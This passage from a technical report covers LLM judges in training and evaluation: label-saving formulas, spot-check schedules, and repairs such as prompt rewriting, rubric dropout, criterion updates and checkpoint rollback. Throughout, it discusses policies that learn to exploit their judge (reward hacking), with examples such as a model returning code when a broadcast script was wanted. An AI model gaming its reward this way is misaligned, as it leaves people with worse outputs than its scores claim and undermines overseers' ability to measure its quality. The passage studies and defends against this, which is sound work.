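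The bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which new instructions improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 while making it shorter. The judge favored longer text, so it scored the two versions almost equally. Its grades still agreed closely with human grades in a labelled sample (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

### How many labels the judge can save

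The judge's grades make each human label go further, and Arawjo gives a formula for how much:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all outputs))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. For the judges in the table of margins, ρ² is about 0.66 and 0.38, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades give about the same precision as 560 and 316 human labels alone, respectively.

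The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many human labels a given precision requires. Kim calculates that when ρ² is 0.70, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge grades are as precise as 200 human labels alone. Adding more judge grades helps little, because the developer would still need 60 human labels to match that precision, however many outputs the judge graded. The developer has to estimate ρ² from an earlier sample, and if training has lowered it since then, the planned number of human labels will be too small.

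Arawjo's simulations suggest that combining human labels with the judge's grades becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where 100 human labels plus the grades are as informative as roughly 150 human labels alone. He recommends dropping the judge's grades when ρ² is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15.

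Thirty labels may be enough to correct an average, but they are too few to check the judge itself. If the judge agrees with people on 27 of 30 outputs, its agreement rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

Kim also considers giving more labels to topics on which the judge is less reliable, but the reduction in labels is modest. When ρ² was 0.8 on one topic and 0.1 on another, the best division of labels reduced the total by up to 12.9%. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%. Because the gain in overall precision is small, the main reason to oversample the highest-scored outputs is to find exploited errors.

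### When to check

A change to the judge model or prompt is the easiest trigger to act on, because the developer usually knows when it happens. It may not require new labels, because human labels don't depend on the judge. The new judge can grade the outputs from the latest spot check, and Fiedler notes that both Rogan–Gladen and PPI allow this. The developer needs a new sample only if the policy, the users or the standard has changed since then.

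Spot checks during training need their own schedule. In the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues, exploitation started at very different steps but usually spread within about 100 steps. Labelling 200 outputs every 100 steps would catch most of this fairly early, but a run of 1,000 steps would need 2,000 labels. A plan that needs fewer labels is to save outputs from every checkpoint, grade them all with a reference judge, and ask people to label the checkpoints where its grades diverge from the training judge's. People should also label outputs from the checkpoint intended for release, even if the judges agree, because both may make the same errors.

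KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, while the number of steps does not. At 0.005 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in agreement to 5 points, so a developer who can tolerate a change of that size can skip checks below this level. At larger distances, KL is only a rough guide. In the three-type example, agreement fell by 12 points at one stage while KL less than doubled, so even checking each time KL doubles could miss a large fall. KL measured on a fixed set of prompts also doesn't reflect changes in what users ask.

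A jump in scores takes no extra work to monitor and is a good reason to label the highest-scored outputs immediately. But it is a weak trigger on its own, because scores also rise when a policy really improves, and an exploit can raise them too gradually to produce a jump.

Calendar checks cover unannounced changes, such as a slow shift in the users or in what labellers accept. A developer could collect 50 labels a week instead of 200 a month. With a large validation set for comparison, 50 labels would usually be enough to detect a 20-point fall, and the monthly total would be enough to detect a 10-point one. But testing every week creates more false alarms, the problem that led Li to use betting tests.

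A sensible default is to run a human spot check after every judge change, before every policy release and at least once a month, with extra checks when scores jump. This schedule is a judgement based on how each kind of failure develops. Studies by Wang and colleagues and by Li measured how fast problems spread or how soon a monitor detects them, but didn't compare schedules for human labelling.

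### What companies and researchers document

Netflix's weekly labelling during tests is a rare documented schedule. Other documented advice mostly concerns changes of model. Fiedler cites guidance from LangChain, which makes software for language-model applications, and from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry blog. Both recommend rerunning the evaluation on the same human-labelled dataset when the judge changes, but this leaves the policy's latest outputs unchecked. OpenAI's advice to try representative requests also applies when a customer switches models.

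Kim describes a common research practice in which developers label a convenience sample, accept the judge if agreement passes some threshold, and then rely on its grades alone. She writes that there is "very little guidance on how much human oversight should be retained" when researchers validate benchmarks. Her formulas help determine how many labels to collect, but not how often to collect them.

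Arawjo asks researchers to report the exact judge version, prompt and settings, how they sampled outputs for labelling, how closely the labellers agreed, and which correction they applied. Fiedler also asks them to report the true-positive and true-negative rates with confidence intervals, and to say whether those rates come from the policy under test or another one. For repeated checks, the developer should also record the dates of the outputs and labels, so readers can tell whether either came before the latest round of training.

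## What to do when a check fails

A failed spot check shows that the judge and people disagree too often on current outputs. While looking for the cause, the developer can still estimate quality from the fresh human labels, alone or combined with the judge's grades. The repair depends on the cause. A better judge prompt may be enough if users have started asking about new topics, but the policy also needs repair if it has learned to exploit the judge.

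### Rewriting the judge prompt

Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated rewriting on 600 German and English online shopping conversations, with human scores from 1 to 5. In each run, a judge graded a stream of 500 turns, and the system received each turn's average human score right after the judge graded it. At turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an optimizer could use those scores to rewrite the judge prompt. The researchers created an output shift by abruptly changing the mix of human scores after turn 214.

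The judge models were GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B. One optimizer rewrote only the scoring rubric, and others chose which labelled examples to show the judge. GEPA used a language model to analyze the judge's mistakes and revise the prompt, while SIMBA added rules and examples. Some runs applied two optimizers in sequence.

The table shows how much rewriting the prompt reduced the judge's average error compared with the original prompt. Negative figures mean the rewritten prompt did worse. All four rows come from the same type of stream.

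| Judge model and optimizer | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rubric (small variant) | 54% | −8% | −4% | 32% |
| GPT, GEPA then examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium variant) | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma, examples (large variant) | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

The small rubric variant lost its advantage partly because the original prompt happened to suit the new mix better. The reported figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.8 points to 0.6, while the rewritten prompt's error rose from 0.38 to 0.67. On another type of stream, the medium rubric variant with the GPT judge went from 55% better to 78% worse. The next rewrite left it 106% worse, and only the last one made it better again, by 36%.

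The way the system chose new prompts may explain that delay. The rubric optimizer wrote twelve candidates and kept whichever did best on a few labelled turns, or kept the current prompt if none beat it. By default, those turns came from the previous round, so at item 265 the optimizer compared candidates using only turns from before the shift. The rewrite at item 417 was the first to use any turns from after it. Kleinkop and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer can avoid the problem by comparing prompts on outputs from after the shift.

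By the end, all twelve combinations of judge model and optimizer beat the original prompt, although most had a smaller advantage than before the shift. The damage also depended on the type of shift, and on a third type of stream, every optimizer's advantage with the GPT judge grew just after the change. No optimizer was best for both judge models, so a developer can't assume that a method tuned on one judge will suit its replacement.

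Kleinkop and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold. Seven of eight such settings matched or beat the fixed schedule. The most responsive setting reduced overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 with the rubric optimizer and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. It also rewrote the prompt most often, so the benefit may not come from timing alone. This test used only the GPT judge and one type of stream.

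These results depend on getting a human score immediately for every turn. A company that labels 50 outputs a week would need about three days to collect 20 scores, and its judge might grade thousands of outputs in that time. Real labels are also noisier than the three-annotator averages the system received.

If the human standard has changed, an obvious way to rewrite the judge prompt is to include the labellers' new guideline. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop et al., 2026) compared a short rubric with the annotators' full guideline on four open-weight judge models. The full guideline improved agreement on toxicity for all four, in one case from an alpha of −0.40 to 0.76, but results on bias and personalization were mixed.

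The study also trained 32 numerical vectors to place before the text prompt, leaving the judge model unchanged. The vectors beat the short rubric in all twelve combinations of model and quality scored, but training them took 9,615 labelled turns and requires access to the model's internals. The vectors trained for toxicity also carried over to ToxiGen, a separate benchmark of standalone texts. The study didn't test the bias and personalization vectors on other data, or either approach after a change in the human standard.

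### Scores before and after a rewrite

A rewritten prompt is a new judge, so the developer has to rescore old outputs after each rewrite to compare scores over time. In the experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues, as many as seven prompts could grade one stream of 500 turns.

Rescoring a random sample of last month's outputs is enough to compare averages, but comparing individual outputs requires rescoring each of them. The new judge also needs its own error rates for any statistical correction, a new baseline for anchor monitoring and possibly a new pass mark. Frequent small improvements to the prompt can therefore take more work than they are worth, and it may be better to combine them in one tested release.

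### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

During training, a developer can make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. A policy that satisfies one criterion with a trick then gets no reward for it on the steps that omit that criterion.

The developer applied the same remaining criteria to all 16 answers to a prompt, because GRPO learns by comparing them. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the developer could keep an unbroken record of full-rubric scores without extra judge calls.

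Dropout adds the most noise to rewards that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for why dropout might favour broad improvement, not as a proven mechanism.

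They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate benchmark prompts. The table shows its average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600) and the best score any checkpoint reached without dropout.

| Policy and field | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late | No dropout, best checkpoint |
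|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak, versus 21.5 without it. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the late average with it. Picking the best of about 30 noisy measurements slightly overstates performance, but that can't explain gaps of 10 points or more in science. Stopping in time would have helped more than dropout, if the developer could tell when to stop.

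The smaller gains could be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. They ran the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The table uses the first score, which is 3 points higher than the score without dropout, but the second shows no gain.

Other ways of choosing criteria also had modest effects. For the 8B medical policy, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly below no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers in a group gave 27.0.

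A version called Block Dropout removes near-duplicate criteria together, so that one can't keep rewarding a trick while the other is absent. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the largest gain came from the second pair of 4B medical runs, and in the first pair ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Dropout can't fill a gap in the rubric. If no criterion penalizes invented details, leaving out some of the other criteria won't discourage them.

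### Updating criteria from the policy's outputs

Developers updated rewards during training before they began training with judge prompts. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect new human preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the approach to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The reward model in that paper had too little data on high-scoring outputs.

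Newer methods update written criteria instead, usually with a language model replacing the human labellers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to research and answer complex questions, keeps adding rules against exploits that appear during training. *AMARIS* (2026) combines a fixed set of criteria with an adjustable one, and its instructions include a warning that drastic changes can destabilize a model that is learning well. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to errors by the model being trained, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require.

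*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tests this approach in detail. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance for the same prompt. If the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a rule that scores any offending answer zero. Otherwise, the judge looks for the most important difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script". The policy returned Python code, so the judge added a rule requiring a broadcast script.

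Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, Qwen's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With two general rules against exploitation, it began to fall around step 220. With *CARE*, it kept rising and reached 47%.

Updating criteria worked less well without a good answer for comparison. In an audit, people agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had the GPT-4.1 answer, but only 67.1% when it didn't. Without those answers, the repair part of *CARE* trained a policy that did worse than the fixed-rubric policy on two of three benchmarks. Adding rules based on exploitation that a judge flags without such an answer could therefore make the reward worse.

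Changing criteria also makes the training curve hard to interpret. Scores in *CARE* dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to the policy being graded against stricter criteria on its next pass through the data. To measure progress, a developer has to grade saved outputs from each checkpoint with one fixed judge.

### Stopping and rolling back

If people find that a policy is exploiting its judge, the developer should stop training against that judge and look for an earlier checkpoint that people still rate highly. The best evidence comes from having people label answers to the same prompts from several checkpoints, shuffled together. Suppose 200 labels per checkpoint give these results:

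| Training step | Judge passes | People pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% |
| 100 | 68% | 65% |
| 200 | 75% | 70% |
| 300 | 80% | 69% |
| 400 | 86% | 57% |

Each figure from the human labels has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. The improvement from step 0 to step 200 is larger than chance would usually produce, but people see no further gain at step 300, so the labels support step 200.

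Step 300 might be just as good on average, but it is riskier. The judge's pass rate for step 300 is 11 percentage points higher than people's, so at least 11% of the labelled outputs are bad but pass the judge. At step 200 that minimum is 5%. Choosing the best of several checkpoints slightly overstates its quality, so the developer should label a fresh sample from step 200 before releasing it.

Having people label every checkpoint is expensive, so the developer can use a reference judge or the self-internalization gap to estimate where the peak is, then have people label only the checkpoints around it.

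Repairing the judge doesn't undo what the policy has learned. The policy's weights still make the exploit likely, and further training changes them only through differences in score between the answers it samples. If all eight answers to a prompt use the exploit, a repaired judge might give them all zero, and tied scores provide no learning signal in GRPO. This could easily happen after long training, because a policy's answers become less varied. In the Rubric Dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues, every science answer sampled late in training from the policy trained without dropout ran to the length limit.

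Wolf and colleagues tested how well policies recover when the reward model improves. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round they retrained the policy's reward model on preferences about the policy's latest outputs. Restarting the policy from its original version each round worked most reliably. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average reference score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights of old and new policies helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

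The fresh preferences helped, and combining them with all the old ones worked best. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Wolf and colleagues used models far smaller than current ones, and they did not test restarting from a good intermediate checkpoint. Such a restart should preserve more useful learning than starting over, provided the model hadn't already learned the exploit by that checkpoint.

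Policies can sometimes unlearn an exploit. In *MONA* (2025), an agent in a simple simulated environment started out exploiting a flaw every time. After the researchers changed the incentives, it learned the intended behaviour, but took about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions about human feedback, the best policy for the repaired reward performs at least as well as a trusted reference policy once further repairs stop changing which policy is best. This guarantee applies to a policy that fully optimizes the repaired reward, so it does not cover an exploiting policy that has only been trained for a few more steps.

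### Checking the repaired judge

A repaired judge needs to be tested on new labels, because even choosing the prompt that does best on a set of labels makes that prompt look better than it is. Suppose thirteen prompts each agree with people 80% of the time, and a developer picks the one that does best on 16 labelled outputs. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the winner will agree with about 95% of those labels on average, although it is no better than the others. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

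The simplest safeguard is to split the spot check at random before anyone reads the disagreements, then use one part to rewrite the prompt and the other for the final test. If the new prompt fails and the developer rewrites it again, the next test needs new labels. After a rollback, the labels should also cover outputs from the restored policy. If training then resumes, further checks are needed because training may exploit another weakness in the judge.

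The developer should also run the new prompt on the old validation set and every known failure, since a rewrite that fixes one problem can cause another. Suppose the old prompt agreed with people on 180 of 200 outputs and the new one agrees on 184. The new prompt may have fixed 14 mistakes and introduced 10. Reading those 10 could reveal a serious problem that isn't visible in the total. If the human standard has changed, people need to relabel the old outputs first, or judgments that correctly follow the new rules will be counted as errors.

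*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test when writing rubrics before training. One language model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The revising model also uses a record of earlier bad answers and fixes.

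Across nine sets of answer pairs, the finished rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%. This suggests that repairs work better when based on actual failures. But language models did all the checking, so the method doesn't replace human labels.

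As after any spot check, the developer should record the new agreement figure together with the judge model, prompt, settings and label date.

### Matching the response to the cause

In this table, "tested" means someone tried the response in an experiment, and "reasoned" means the argument for it is based on how the failure works.

| Diagnosis | Response | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge change | Return to the old version if possible; otherwise withhold the new judge, rescore old outputs or calibrate | Tested on planned model swaps by Zhang and Yang; reasoned for unannounced changes |
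| Output shift | Rewrite the prompt with labelled current outputs, then test it on others | Rewriting tested by Kleinkop and colleagues with immediate labels; choosing prompts only on outputs from after the shift is reasoned |
| Exploited judge | Stop, return to the last checkpoint that people support, repair the judge or rubric, then resume training | Restarting from the original policy tested by Wolf and colleagues with simulated labels; updating criteria during training tested by Li and colleagues; restarting from a checkpoint chosen by people is reasoned |
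| Standard change | Update the labelling guideline, relabel old outputs and rewrite the prompt to match | Reasoned; Janusko and colleagues tested giving the judge a guideline, but not a change of standard |
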